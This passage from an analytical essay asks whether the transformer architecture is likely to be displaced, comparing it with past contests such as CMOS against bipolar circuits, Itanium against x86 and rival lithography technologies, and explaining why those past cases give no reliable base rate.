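| CMOS and bipolar mainframes | Low: existing programs still ran | High: Hitachi doubled its speed | Robust coexistence |
| Microprocessors and vector machines | High: networks, rewritten programs | Low at an affordable price | Resilience illusion |
| Itanium and x86 | High: compilers, new programs | High: AMD's 64-bit extension | Robust resilience |
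| Lisp machines and ordinary computers | High: applications | High: faster chips, better compilers | Robust resilience |
| Josephson junctions or nanotubes and CMOS | High: materials, manufacturing | High: decades of smaller transistors | Robust resilience |
| Hybrids and full attention | Fairly low: much of the software now exists | High: sparse and compressed attention | Robust coexistence |
| Purely recurrent models and attention | Fairly low, for the same reason | High | Robust coexistence, if recall improves |
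| Radical designs and the transformer | High: software, training methods, proof at scale | High | Robust resilience |

Two of the past cases fit imperfectly. CMOS reached half of System/390 sales in two years, as fast as the quickest lithography cases, perhaps because IBM stopped developing the alternative. Vector machines fell rapidly after a long delay, as predicted, but the Earth Simulator suggests that they had more room to improve than the table indicates.

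Retrofitting also makes hybrids easier to adopt, so the main obstacle to a quick takeover is that attention keeps getting more efficient. If that progress stopped, for example because nobody could reduce the indexer's quadratic computation any further, hybrids would move into the cell for fast replacement.

Purely recurrent models are harder to place because their weakness in exact recall comes from the models themselves, so better software around them would not fix it. Developers of radical designs such as the Continuous Thought Machine would have to create much of the surrounding technology and also show that the designs work well at scale. The table omits diffusion language models because most of them are transformers.

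### What is different about neural networks

Replacing one type of neural network layer with another is far easier than replacing one type of transistor with another. A developer can change a few hundred lines of code and try the new layer in the next training run, while a new type of transistor may need a new factory. Adner and Kapoor put the price of a modern lithography machine at over $20 million, and a single production line may use scores of them.

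Developers also replace their models often, so a choice of architecture doesn't bind them for long. MiniMax went from a linear-attention hybrid to full attention and then to sparse attention in about a year and a half. Developers' customers have even less to change. Those who just exchange text with a model can usually switch to another without knowing which architecture it uses, whereas Itanium's customers needed new versions of their programs.

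Hybrids also allow partial adoption, which has happened before. Intel made early versions of the Pentium with a mixture of CMOS and bipolar circuits, then moved to CMOS alone. Google Translate likewise combined a transformer with a recurrent network before eventually moving to transformers alone. Two examples can't show that Kimi K3's design is temporary too, but they do show that a successful hybrid can later be replaced.

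These differences suggest that a better architecture could spread faster than a better transistor, but testing one is difficult. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and a fair comparison at that scale would require two such runs. Small tests may not settle the matter because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, they could rule out a design that would win at large scale. More research, even by AI, would not be enough either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly favored large scales and argues that, if so, better algorithms would bring large gains only once developers had the compute to use them.

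Secrecy makes the evidence about AI designs worse. Adner and Kapoor could obtain sales figures and technical specifications for every generation of lithography machine, but an AI company that tries a new design and abandons it seldom releases its test scores. Outsiders can therefore miss a failure that would discourage others.

### Why the cases give no base rate

The rate at which past challengers won can't simply be applied to the transformer, because it depends on which challengers are counted. The lithography study shows this problem even in an industry with unusually complete records. Seven of the ten newcomers (70%) overtook the incumbent, but the study left out technologies that never reached the market. Adding the two it mentions, ion-beam and electron-projection lithography, lowers the figure to 58%.

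Changing the definition of a technology matters far more. Eight of the ten newcomers were forms of optical lithography, and an earlier study by Rebecca Henderson had treated all optical machines as one technology. By that definition, the only challengers among the ten were electron beams and X-rays, and neither won. The result also depends on when the count stops, because extreme ultraviolet lithography, which its developers first called soft X-ray lithography, entered mass production in 2019.

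The same problem arises with the transformer, because the number of replacements since 2017 depends on whether hybrids or new attention mechanisms count.

The computing cases are also not independent. Mass production of ordinary silicon chips helped CMOS displace bipolar mainframes and microprocessors displace vector machines, and it also helped defeat Lisp machines and the Cray-3. Treating these as four separate contests would count the same cause four times. The computing cases are also well known because someone built a product or spent a great deal of money, while most ideas for a new computer or neural network disappear after a paper or two. Nobody knows how many such ideas failed, so the success rate can't be estimated reliably.
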